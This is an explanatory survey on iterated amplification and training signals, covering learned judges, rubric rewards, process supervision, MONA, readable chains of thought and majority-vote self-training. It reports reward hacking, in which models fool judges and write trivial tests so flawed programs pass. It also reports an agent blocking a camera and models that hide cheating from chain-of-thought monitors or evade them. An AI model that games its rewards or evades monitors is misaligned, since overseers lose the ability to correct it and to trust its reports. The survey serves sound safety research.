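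Larger judges were harder to fool on average, but they could still be fooled. A set of simple tricks fooled a general 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model 1.2% of the time and a math-specialized version of the same size 12.0% of the time. Many of these tricks also fooled the original small judge when Huang and colleagues tried them directly, although no model had exploited that judge in training. They suspect that the models they trained were too weak to find the tricks.

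Other groups have seen the same thing in less controlled settings. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. *Gaia2* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for AI assistants, reports that an agent in training inserted increasingly complex code into its messages until the judge accepted them. An extra check on style stopped this.

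Learned judges also have an advantage, because they can recognize right answers that rules reject. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found little difference between the two kinds of verifier on problems with simple answers, but a strong language model was much better when the answers were complicated mathematical expressions. In most of these mathematics experiments, though, the judge could compare each response with a known correct answer. An amplified overseer would have no such answer, so its task would be harder than the one these judges sometimes failed.

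### Overseers that think longer or split the question

Two lines of work come closer to an amplified overseer. One has the judge reason before deciding. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models on tasks without checkable answers, using either ordinary or reasoning judges, and then scored the results with a stronger "gold-standard" judge. With ordinary judges, the models' reward during training kept rising while their gold-standard scores eventually fell.

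Reasoning judges prevented that pattern, and the models they trained scored well with the gold-standard judge. But according to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the models did so partly by learning to fool that judge too. They won 89.6% of comparisons in the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark. The judges' reasoning seems to have ruled out crude tricks but not ones that also work on a stronger judge. In amplification, the group is supposed to be the strongest judge available, so there might be no better judge to reveal that a model had learned to fool it. The experiment differs from amplification, though, in that each judge worked alone and no person took part.

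The other line of work splits the judgment into parts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions using rubrics, lists of specific things a good answer should contain. A judge decides whether a response meets each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items met. H similarly divides a question that is too big to judge as a whole.

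Mahmoud and colleagues measured what share of the items that the judge began to credit during training were unanimously rejected by a panel of three stronger models. On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% with a weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge got worse after step 200, while the other kept improving. A better overseer therefore made exploitation much less common, which is the best support here for the idea behind amplification.

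However, judges still made errors after the judgment was split into separate items. About a third of the errors came from items with two requirements, which the judge credited when only one was met. In the transit case, an item might require a recommendation to compare both the cost of the designs and the number of people they serve, and a judge might credit a recommendation that discusses only cost. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but both made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions.

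The choice of rubric items caused a separate problem that a better judge could not fix. According to Gupta and Joshi, models asked for an overall verdict without the rubric preferred the original model's answers to those of the model trained with the strong judge on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, because the rubrics mostly rewarded including more content. H could make the same mistake by asking the wrong subquestions. Unlike a rubric, H can read the answer and ask a follow-up question, but these experiments do not test whether that would be enough.

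Consulting more copies may also help less than it appears to. Another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that a panel of nine leading language models provided about as much information as two independent judges, because the models made the same mistakes. By the standard formula, n judges whose errors have a correlation of c are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones, so a correlation of about 0.44 reduces nine to two. Copies of a single model would probably agree even more closely, so when H asks several copies of X the same question, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

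One finding favors an overseer that improves along with the model. In a study of judges that had no reference answer, one judge caught 68% of the wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger models. Christiano expected a fixed judge to fall behind in this way. Amplification would update the overseer each round, but the study did not test whether updating the judge would prevent the decline.

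The human's share of the work also matters. In the 2018 design, H′, a model that imitates H, supplies most of the answers, and a model under training could exploit H′ as it could any other learned judge. In Egashira's arithmetic experiments, a perfect verifier replaced the faulty one at intervals. Doing this every tenth step was enough when the exploit would otherwise have caused accuracy to level off. Preventing a collapse took a perfect check every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. If H′ had a weakness that easy to exploit, H would have to do much of the work that H′ was meant to take over. Continually retraining H′ might remove such weaknesses before they did much harm.

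X would be under less pressure to exploit H′ if it learned only by imitation, as it did in 2018, because it would copy the group's answers rather than search for ones the group would wrongly approve. But imitation can pass on an existing exploit. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned six models on examples of reasoning, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within the first 100 steps of subsequent reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed.

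## Supervising the reasoning or supervising the result

Outcome-based training rewards the final result, whatever reasoning led to it, so a trick that passes the verifier gets the same reward as a sound solution. Process-based training instead rewards each step because an overseer judges it sound, regardless of the result it leads to. Iterated amplification is mostly process-based. When H compares the two transit designs, nobody knows how either would turn out, so H can only judge whether the comparison makes sense.

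### Ought's case for process

Ought, the organization that built the AI research assistant Elicit, argued for process-based systems in 2022. It placed machine learning systems on a spectrum. At the outcome-based end, developers train a whole system at once to score well on a final measure. At the process-based end, they divide the task in a way people can understand and supervise the reasoning in each part. People already rely on process when they cannot learn from results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

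A system that advises on business decisions could be outcome-based or process-based. Developers would reward an outcome-based adviser for recommending trades, hires and product launches that later made money. They would train a process-based adviser to imitate choices that a human supervisor, after a thorough evaluation with AI tools, judged sensible before the results were known. A mixed version would use predicted profits only to choose among options that the supervisor already considered about equally good.

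Like amplification, this approach relies on the assumption that someone can break long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own. Ought calls this factored cognition. People can then demonstrate the short tasks or rate attempts at them. The system can also learn to divide up the work, as H′ learns to choose H's subquestions. Ought credits any new ideas in its argument mainly to Christiano and to Jonathan Uesato, a DeepMind researcher.

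Ought expected that supervising the reasoning would let AI help with work such as long-range forecasting and policy, where outcome data are hard or impossible to collect. Ought also expected this approach to be safer, because a model can't learn to game an outcome measure it isn't trained on.

But Ought also predicted that outcome-based optimization would be an attractor, something developers tend to move toward and find hard to leave. Once a system has an overall score, its developers can almost always raise it by training all the parts together. The parts then stop doing the separate jobs that made them understandable. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end training had already replaced more structured systems. Ought added that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for reinforcement learning on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process.

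Ought suggested that process-based systems might also be an attractor if one part of the system reviewed proposed changes and rejected any that raised the score by making a component harder to understand. A commenter asked why anyone would install such a reviewer given the strong pressure to raise the score. He thought modular systems were more likely to survive because sharing components makes them cheaper, as when one general vision network serves many robots. Another commenter replied that developers have their own reason to care about process, because a system trained only on its results may fail in unfamiliar conditions.

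Reasoning models support Ought's prediction for mathematics and code. DeepSeek tried scoring individual steps, then dropped this and rewarded final answers. Ought had hoped that impressive results from process-based feedback would change researchers' tastes, but the impressive results came from rewarding outcomes. This does not affect Ought's argument about tasks with no usable outcome, such as choosing a transit system. Researchers will probably have to show the value of process-based methods on those tasks, since the methods are unlikely to outperform outcome-based training where a verifier exists.

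A third commenter objected to Ought's case, doubting that process-based systems stay easier to understand as they grow. He thought that if he knew the outcome a model was trained for and its training environment, he could predict its failures better than those of a human-written system with thousands of lines of code. He suggested using scarce human attention to specify the outcome better. His objection applies equally to amplification, since a tree of subquestions with thousands of nodes could be just as hard to check as a whole, even if every node is clear.

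### Two things called process supervision

Researchers use the term "process supervision" for two methods with different aims. In one, they label each step by whether it is correct or likely to lead to the right answer, to help a model reach right answers more often. In the other, the only one that resembles amplification, an overseer approves or rejects each step on its merits, and the final result doesn't affect the reward.

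The difference is clearest when a computer labels the steps. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes how Math-Shepherd, a 2023 method, avoids the cost of human labels by sampling several ways to continue from a step and estimating the step's quality from their success. Suppose a model is fixing a program. One step is to work out why a loop stops too early, and 40 of 100 continuations from there pass the tests. Another is to look up the outputs that the tests expect, and 95 of 100 continuations pass. Labels made this way would favor looking up the outputs, which an overseer who read the two steps would reject.

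Human labels can also depend on the answer. In the DeepMind experiments that introduced much of this vocabulary, annotators saw a reference solution and marked the first major mistake in the model's solution. A major mistake was a false statement or a step the model would have to undo to reach the correct answer. In mathematics, sound steps and steps toward the right answer are usually the same, so it is hard to distinguish supervising the reasoning from supervising the result in mathematical experiments.

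### Early experiments on mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran those experiments in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured the share of problems with a wrong final answer and the trace error, which is the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong step.

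Their most process-based method was to train the model to imitate solutions written by people. Their most outcome-based method was an early relative of RLVR. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and was trained on those with the right final answer, for up to five rounds. Some versions added a reward model to score solutions. An outcome-trained scorer learned from whether the final answer was right, while a step-trained scorer learned from the annotators' labels. At test time the model again wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a scorer selected one. All figures in the table are percentages.

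| Training | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitating human solutions | Step-trained scorer | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome-trained scorer | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome-trained scorer | 16.6 | 12.4 |
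| Reinforcement learning on an outcome-trained scorer | Outcome-trained scorer | 13.8 | 5.5 |

With a majority vote, the two kinds of training gave almost the same share of right answers. Training on final answers needed at most four tokens of human-written text per question, compared with hundreds for imitation, but it produced more solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. For example, when asked how many face masks a character uses every two days, the model wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and got the correct answer, 12.

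The trace error figures are imprecise because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both annotators had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough. For imitation, the range was 4.8% to 18.0%. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single comparison, since training directly on final answers gave a higher trace error than imitation both with and without a scorer.

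Unexpectedly, the outcome-trained scorer behaved much like a judge of steps. Its predictions matched the annotators' step labels 85% of the time, but matched the labels it had trained on, which recorded whether the final answer was right, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier to learn than working out the answer. When they based the model's reward on this scorer's ratings instead of directly on right answers, trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

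Uesato and colleagues warn against concluding from mathematics, where a wrong step rarely helps reach the right answer, that process-based training is unnecessary elsewhere. In other settings, bad behavior such as manipulating users can produce a highly rated result. They recommend outcome-based feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists and process-based feedback elsewhere. They also note that process-based training depends on people understanding the task. A program can optimize a chip layout for power and area without anyone knowing why the layout works, but an overseer who judged each design choice would need to be an expert. They name amplification as one way to give overseers that understanding.

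### The "negative alignment tax"

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison on a larger scale and with harder problems. They had people label about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark, trained a scorer on the labels, and used it to choose the best of many solutions to each test problem. The chosen solution was right for 78% of a representative sample of problems. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), this was about 8% better than with an outcome-trained scorer. The advantage grew as the scorers had more solutions to choose from.

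OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), said that process supervision had a "negative alignment tax", at least in mathematics, because it gave better results and also trained the model to reason in ways people endorse. An alignment tax is the performance that developers lose by using a safer method, and a high tax discourages them from using it. With a negative tax, companies would adopt the safer method out of self-interest. The announcement added that nobody knew how far this would hold outside mathematics.

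Reasoning models undermined this hope in mathematics itself. DeepSeek reached far higher scores by rewarding only final answers. By 2025, a company that wanted the strongest mathematical model had good reason to choose outcome-based training.

Lightman's result may still be correct. His group compared two ways to train a scorer that ranks finished solutions, while DeepSeek was choosing a reward for a long training run, in which the model has many chances to find the scorer's mistakes. DeepSeek found that a scorer can be better at picking a solution but worse as a training reward, so the 2023 result was not good evidence that process-based training would take fewer resources overall.

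Researchers are still working on step labels. *LeanPRM* gets them from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a scorer that reads proofs written in ordinary language. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned step-scorer brings back the gaming and opacity that verifiable rewards had removed, and proposes replacing the scorer with a program that checks each step. Both projects aim to get more right answers on problems that have them, and neither helps an overseer judge work that has no such answer, such as a transit plan.

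### Whether step labels are needed at all

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, examined mathematically how much a learner loses by seeing only results. In their setting, a policy takes L steps, each with a true reward, and the outcome is the sum of those rewards. Process data include every reward, while outcome data include only the total. The learner uses a fixed set of n past sequences to predict how well a new policy would do.

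Learning from outcomes looks much harder because a new policy may favor sequences that rarely occur in the data. Suppose the new policy always takes an action that the old policy took half the time, at each of 20 steps. Each action is then twice as likely as it was under the old policy, but the whole sequence is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely. If the amount of data needed grew with the ratio for whole sequences, learning from outcomes would be impractical for long tasks.

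Jia and colleagues prove that it can grow with the figure for single steps. The learner picks, from a set 𝓡 of candidate reward functions, the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals. Let J(π) be the true value of a policy π and Ĵ(π) the value that the chosen function predicts. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ L^(3/2) · √(C · log(|𝓡|/δ) / n)

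Here C is the largest factor by which π is more likely than the old policy to be in a given situation and take a given action. In the example, C is 2 if the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices. If L doubles and C stays the same, the bound requires eight times as much data for the same accuracy, so the amount of data grows quickly with L, but not exponentially.

The proof must account for errors that cancel. A learned reward function could rate one step too high and a later step too low by the same amount, and still match the total. But many sequences reach the same situation by different routes and then diverge. The errors can cancel in all of them only if nearly the same error has built up by that point on every route. The totals therefore contain more information about individual steps than they seem to. Jia and colleagues conclude that if process supervision works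 better in practice, the likely cause is a weakness in the algorithms rather than a lack of information in the outcomes.

This conclusion holds only if the outcome is the sum of step rewards, the true reward function is among the candidates, and the old data cover what the new policy does. The last assumption is a serious problem for language models. If each token counts as a step, the situation at any point is the whole text so far, so different texts never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering single steps then amounts to covering whole sequences, which brings back the exponential factor. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why R1 could learn from final answers alone.

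The result also depends on the learner having a fixed set of data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that collect data as they go, as RLVR does. It gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes under suitable conditions. It also constructs a two-step problem in which the reward depends on d unknown numbers. The amount of data needed to solve it grows roughly as d² with step rewards, but exponentially in d with outcome rewards only. So the value of step rewards can range from almost nothing to essential, even when every reward is accurate.

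Another theorem by Jia and colleagues is more useful for understanding amplification. They prove that rewarding each step by its advantage leads to the same best policy as rewarding the outcome. A step's advantage is how much it changes the expected final reward, which developers can estimate by sampling continuations. Rewarding steps this way may speed up learning, but if the best way to get a high outcome reward is to exploit a faulty verifier, that is also the best way to get high step rewards. Changing that requires a judgment that does not come from the outcome.

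### Approving one step at a time

Even independent judgments of each step may not be enough, because standard reinforcement learning adds up the rewards over a whole task and so reinforces an early step that makes later rewards easier to get. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to prevent this.

With MONA, training optimizes each action only for the reward that the action itself receives:

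r = rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The optimization is short-sighted, but the model can still learn to plan ahead, because an overseer who sees the point of a preparatory step will reward it. The overseer can take as long as necessary and use any help available. The one restriction is that approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action.

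Farquhar and colleagues tested this by having Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, first write tests for a programming problem and then write a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the program depended on how many of the tests it passed.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy, such as tests with the same expected output every time. It then wrote programs that passed these tests without solving the problem. The measured reward was high, but the programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. A model trained with MONA was rewarded in the same way at each step. Its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on the withheld tests. The pattern held over ten runs of each method.

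For example, suppose easy tests and thorough tests both earn 0.9 for correctness, and the program that follows earns 1.0 with easy tests and 0.5 with thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors easy tests because their total reward is 1.9, compared with 1.4 for thorough tests. Under MONA, the reward for writing the tests is 0.9 either way, so training gives the model no reason to make them easier.

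The experiment was small and somewhat artificial. It had only two steps, and because Gemini was already good at such problems, Farquhar and colleagues prompted it to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve it. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that only returns the expected outputs. If an overseer can be fooled about one action, the model could still learn to fool them, as models did with learned judges in other experiments.

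Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on results. In a loan-decision task, they scored the model's first step by letting a frozen model finish the task and checking how well it did. The model being trained again learned to exploit the score, even though training still optimized one step at a time. This is good evidence that the source of approval matters as well as its timing.

MONA's drawback is that the model learns only plans that the overseer expects to work. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. No human overseer would have approved it beforehand. The rules of Go define success exactly, so a winning move is good even if no one understands it. In other settings, a surprising plan that scores well may be a discovery or may exploit a flaw in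 the score, and the overseer can't always tell which. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems, because the harm those systems can do is limited.

Short-sighted agents lose less performance when the approval is better. In a simple grid world, where an agent could block a camera to collect extra reward, a fully short-sighted agent did the task properly when the approval was accurate. As the approval got noisier, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, which made it more likely to block the camera.

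Amplification is meant to supply better approval. Copies of X could help H see why an unusual step is a good one, so that fewer good plans go unrewarded. MONA addresses a risk that amplification leaves open. If developers train X by reinforcement learning over many actions, X might take steps only to make H's later judgments more favorable. Both proposals grew out of Christiano's 2014 idea of approval-directed agents, which Farquhar and colleagues say had a similar aim.

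MONA would not change R1-Zero's mathematics training. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as everything a model writes before it gets a reward or a response from its environment, so a chain of thought and its final answer together are a single step. MONA becomes relevant when reasoning models act as agents, running programs and reacting to the results over hours.

### Reasoning that people can read

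RLVR doesn't score the chain of thought, but people can still read it. In late 2024, Abram Demski argued in *o1 is a bad idea* that this kind of training makes the chain of thought less informative. When GPT-4 reasons step by step, he wrote, the text is in a weak sense how it reaches its answer, because the model learned language from human writing and reads its own reasoning much as it reads anything else. Training like o1's rewards any text that leads to better answers. The text may help because its reasoning is good, or because certain phrases prompt the model in useful ways that have little to do with their meaning, so the model could in principle develop a private language.

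This resembles the drift that Ought predicted. Models first learn to write out their reasoning by imitating people, and outcome-based training then adjusts that reasoning to raise the score. R1-Zero's mixed-language reasoning was a mild example, but DeepSeek corrected it with little loss of performance, so there is no sign that losing readability was necessary at that stage.

Demski also had the broader worry that relying more on reinforcement learning would bring back the older problem of having to specify human values exactly. Language models had eased that problem by absorbing many human concepts from text, so a model asked for a plan to cure cancer would not propose killing every living thing.

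A commenter replied that models trained to reason aloud might be safer than the alternatives, provided that their chains of thought are faithful, meaning that the text reflects the reasoning that actually produces the answer. Another commenter ranked four kinds of system from safest to most dangerous:

1. models with only light training on human feedback, which outside software organizes into larger systems
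2. models trained to write long chains of thought, with measures to keep them faithful
3. the same without those measures, so that the text drifts into a specialized jargon
4. models that do their long reasoning internally and not in text

He expected the order to be reversed for capability and predicted that companies would move down the list. The safest option resembles the amplification step, because both get better answers by combining many calls to a model. In his view, a faithful chain of thought lets developers see when their attempts to instil values in a model have failed, so that they can try something else, but it does not make the model share those values.

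Other replies were more hopeful that models would keep reasoning in readable language. One commenter pointed out that a model can't easily abandon ordinary language, because when it backtracks it relies heavily on what it learned from human text to decide what to try next. He also thought a new language for mathematics would probably be intelligible, since it would have to connect with automatic checking. Someone else replied that few people can follow Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, even though it is written in a kind of mathematical English. Demski agreed that work on faithful chains of thought was important, and perhaps the most promising direction for safety research at the leading companies.

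Another reader thought that OpenAI had probably used process supervision for o1, and wondered whether having a model check that each step was correct, relevant and understandable would answer Demski's concerns. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed in an experiment the danger of adding such a check to outcome-based training. One language model monitored another's chain of thought for signs of cheating on programming tasks. When the researchers also penalized the second model for reasoning that the monitor flagged, it kept cheating, but the monitor no longer detected it. OpenAI recommended that developers not train chains of thought to look good.

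This doesn't show that process-based training fails on its own. In Baker's experiment, cheating still earned the outcome reward, so training favored cheating without mentioning it. Training that rewarded only approved steps, one at a time, would not have rewarded the cheating. But developers who use outcome rewards must choose between training the model on how its chain of thought reads and using that chain of thought as independent evidence about the model. If they want the evidence, they should also hide the reasoning from any grader that scores the answer, because the grader may give higher scores when the reasoning looks good and so unintentionally train the model on how it reads.

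Avoiding such pressure may not be enough to keep chains of thought informative. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its model card, quoted in The Stack, reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. This means that the chain of thought contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves, according to a passage from the card reproduced in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

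OpenAI says models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text, which suggests that the model can evade monitoring mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety and security restrictions. These results, all from OpenAI's own tests, are consistent with a model that behaves better but is harder to check. That combination is awkward because the chain of thought is one way to find out whether a model behaves well.

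Nobody has established that outcome-based training caused the decline. Astra reportedly also has a new design, the looped Transformer, which runs information through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation between written words. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies extending the technique until a model's reasoning was completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

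Amplification depends less on readable chains of thought, because H reads the questions and answers exchanged with the copies of X. Distillation discards the reasoning, so the trained X may show less of its working than R1 does. But H can't supervise reasoning that stays hidden inside a copy. As each copy does more of the work itself, H has to judge larger pieces by their answers alone, and supervision of those pieces becomes outcome-based again.

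## Amplify-and-distill training without an answer key

In several experiments, a model has learned from the results of its own extra work, with no stored answers to grade them. These experiments are closer to iterated amplification than R1's training is. But most leave out H, and some still use an answer key in another way, such as by having the model read a reference solution during training.

### Five algorithmic tasks

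Christiano and colleagues first tried the method in 2018 on five small computational problems. In one, the model receives a permutation, a rule that shuffles 64 items, and must compute where a given item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. The others included adding up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern, and finding the distance between two points in a network.

A hand-written program played H. To find σ¹³(x), it asked X for σ⁶(x), asked X where six more shuffles would take that item, and then looked up the result of one last shuffle. Training used no answer key, although the program could look up correct answers to the most basic questions, such as where one shuffle sends an item, and its method of combining answers was always right. X had to learn to answer all the harder questions from its own earlier answers.

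X learned all five tasks. It was at worst modestly slower to learn than a model trained on correct answers, and it used about twice the computation per question. The model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples, while amplification used the hand-written program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, because H′ quickly learned to imitate it. This supports the idea that a little expert guidance on how to split questions can replace a lot of labelled data, at least when the splits are simple.

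The loop could also find answers that X had not proposed. On the network task, the program sometimes compared X's proposed first step with a randomly chosen neighboring point and kept whichever X judged closer to the destination.

Christiano and colleagues say their experiments don't show whether people can break interesting real-world tasks into parts, or whether a model could learn the messy ways people would do it. Each question also had one right answer, so H had no value judgments to pass on.

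### Summarizing whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang, Christiano and colleagues used people instead of the hand-written program and novels instead of the toy problems. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, but the model, GPT-3, could process only 2,048 tokens at a time. A fixed algorithm cut each book into passages. The model summarized the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book.

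People provided the training signal by writing summaries for the model to imitate or choosing the better of two that it had written. A reward model was trained on their choices. To judge the summary of a long section, a person read only the model's summaries of its parts. Collecting the same data from people who had first read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much per item. The training used no answer key, and it is still one of the clearest cases of people using a model's work to supervise a task too large for them to judge directly.

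For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's on a scale of 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

Because these raters knew the whole book, they could notice mistakes that the people supervising the training could not see. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The wider chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also point to mysteries, where a detail matters only in light of a later chapter, and to a slowly building romance, where each sign is too minor to include in a chapter summary. The same thing could happen to a transit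 plan if each copy of X left out a delay on its own route as minor and nobody added up the delays.

The study covers only half of iterated amplification. Wu and colleagues did not distill the tree into a model that summarizes a book directly. They also used a fixed way of splitting the text, so they did not test whether H, or a model imitating H, could learn to choose good subquestions. More training on the upper levels of the tree didn't help. Models trained on one small branch did about as well as those trained on the full tree, and the last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

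### How errors compound

Ratings for whole-book summaries were significantly lower than ratings for any single step, because mistakes at each level feed into the next. Errors compound the same way over the steps of a long solution. If an answer depends on 20 subtasks and each succeeds 98% of the time, all 20 succeed only 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% of the time. To raise that to 90%, each subtask would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time. If each of the 20 subtasks also splits into 20, and each of the resulting 400 succeeds 98% of the time, all 400 succeed only about 0.03% of the time.

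The 2018 experiments had a mild version of this problem. The group was slightly less accurate on questions at one depth than X was on questions one level below, and X was always less accurate than the group it imitated. Distillation can also make an error permanent. If H doesn't notice a bad subanswer, the resulting answer becomes a training target, and every copy of the next X may repeat the mistake.

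These figures assume that one failure ruins the answer, which is often false. A book summary can still be good if it misses a detail, and a recommendation between two transit designs may be right even if one cost estimate is wrong. H can also look for contradictions. The 2018 program returned a question mark when X's answers were inconsistent.

Another remedy is to do each subtask several times. With three attempts at 98% reliability, at least two are right 99.9% of the time, so all 20 subtasks succeed about 98% of the time. But this calculation assumes that the attempts fail independently. Three copies of a model that see only the passage about the heroine's hand will probably all mistake it for a marriage proposal.

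### Majority voting as an amplification step

The simplest way to get better answers from a model is to ask it the same question many times and take the most common answer. This is an amplification step without H or subquestions, and it needs no answer key.

Suppose the right answer makes up 40% of a model's samples and no wrong answer makes up more than 10%. A single attempt is usually wrong, but a vote over 64 samples will almost always pick the right answer. If the right answer instead makes up 30% and one wrong answer makes up 40%, the wrong answer wins the vote about 81% of the time with 64 samples, and almost always with 1,000. Distillation then teaches the model to give the wrong answer directly. Accuracy keeps improving with the number of samples, as the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states, but only on average, over a set of questions where the most common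 answer is usually right.

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) distilled majority votes into PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They sampled 32 chains of thought from the model for each question, kept those that reached the most common answer, and fine-tuned the model on them. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics, measured with majority voting both times, rose from 74.4% before training to 82.1% after. A single chain of thought after training was about as accurate as a majority vote before it.

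Some of the training examples paired a question with the voted answer and left out the reasoning. Training on these examples is distillation in Christiano's sense. Accuracy also improved when the model had to answer without reasoning first. The training used no answer key, although people had written a few worked examples for the prompts. The result shows that voting can support one useful round of amplification and distillation, but not how long the gains would continue over further rounds.

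### Test-time reinforcement learning

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeats the vote throughout training. For each question, the model writes 64 answers, and the most common one becomes the label in place of an answer key. GRPO then updates the model on 32 of the answers. The next vote uses the updated model, so the labels change as the model does. Zuo and colleagues call the method test-time reinforcement learning because they trained on each benchmark's own questions, without showing the model the correct answers.

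The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly before and after training. AMC is an easier mathematics contest than AIME, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
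| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains are large in mathematics and small in science, where one model got slightly worse. Training on the test questions makes the scores hard to compare with ordinary ones, but a model trained on one benchmark also improved on the others. On MATH-500, training on votes did nearly as well as training on the real answers.

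The loop also produced models more accurate than its first set of labels, as iterated amplification requires. After training, single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were more accurate than the original model's votes over 64 answers. A small model's average score on AMC ended more than 20 points above its original voting score.

Zuo and colleagues attribute the success on hard problems partly to what they call a "Lucky Hit". Early in training on AIME, the voted label was right for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of individual rewards were correct. Wrong answers were so varied that most didn't match the voted label even when that label was wrong, so they correctly received a reward of 0.

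That 92% is less reassuring than it sounds, because most rewards can be correct even when the vote picks a wrong answer. Suppose 64 answers include ten copies of one wrong answer, two copies of the right one, and 52 other wrong answers that are scattered. The vote picks the repeated wrong answer and correctly gives the 52 others no reward, so 81% of the rewards are correct even though the only answers rewarded are wrong. The quantity J, which has to be positive for training to favor right answers, is about −0.16 on this problem. The improvement probably comes from problems where the vote is right, and carries over to the others because the same model solves them all. However, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that incorrect votes can also improve reasoning, so this explanation may be incomplete.

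The method did worse where the model knew less. When Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. A weaker general model, Mistral-Nemo, fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME. Some runs also failed because the sampling temperature or batch size was poorly chosen.

Responses became much shorter, falling from an average of 2,339 tokens to 624 on the easiest level, whereas R1-Zero's responses grew longer. The model may have learned to think more efficiently, or it may have learned to stop rambling once it had an answer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites other reasons for caution about such gains, including leaked test questions and studies in which meaningless rewards also raised scores.

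### When agreement replaces accuracy

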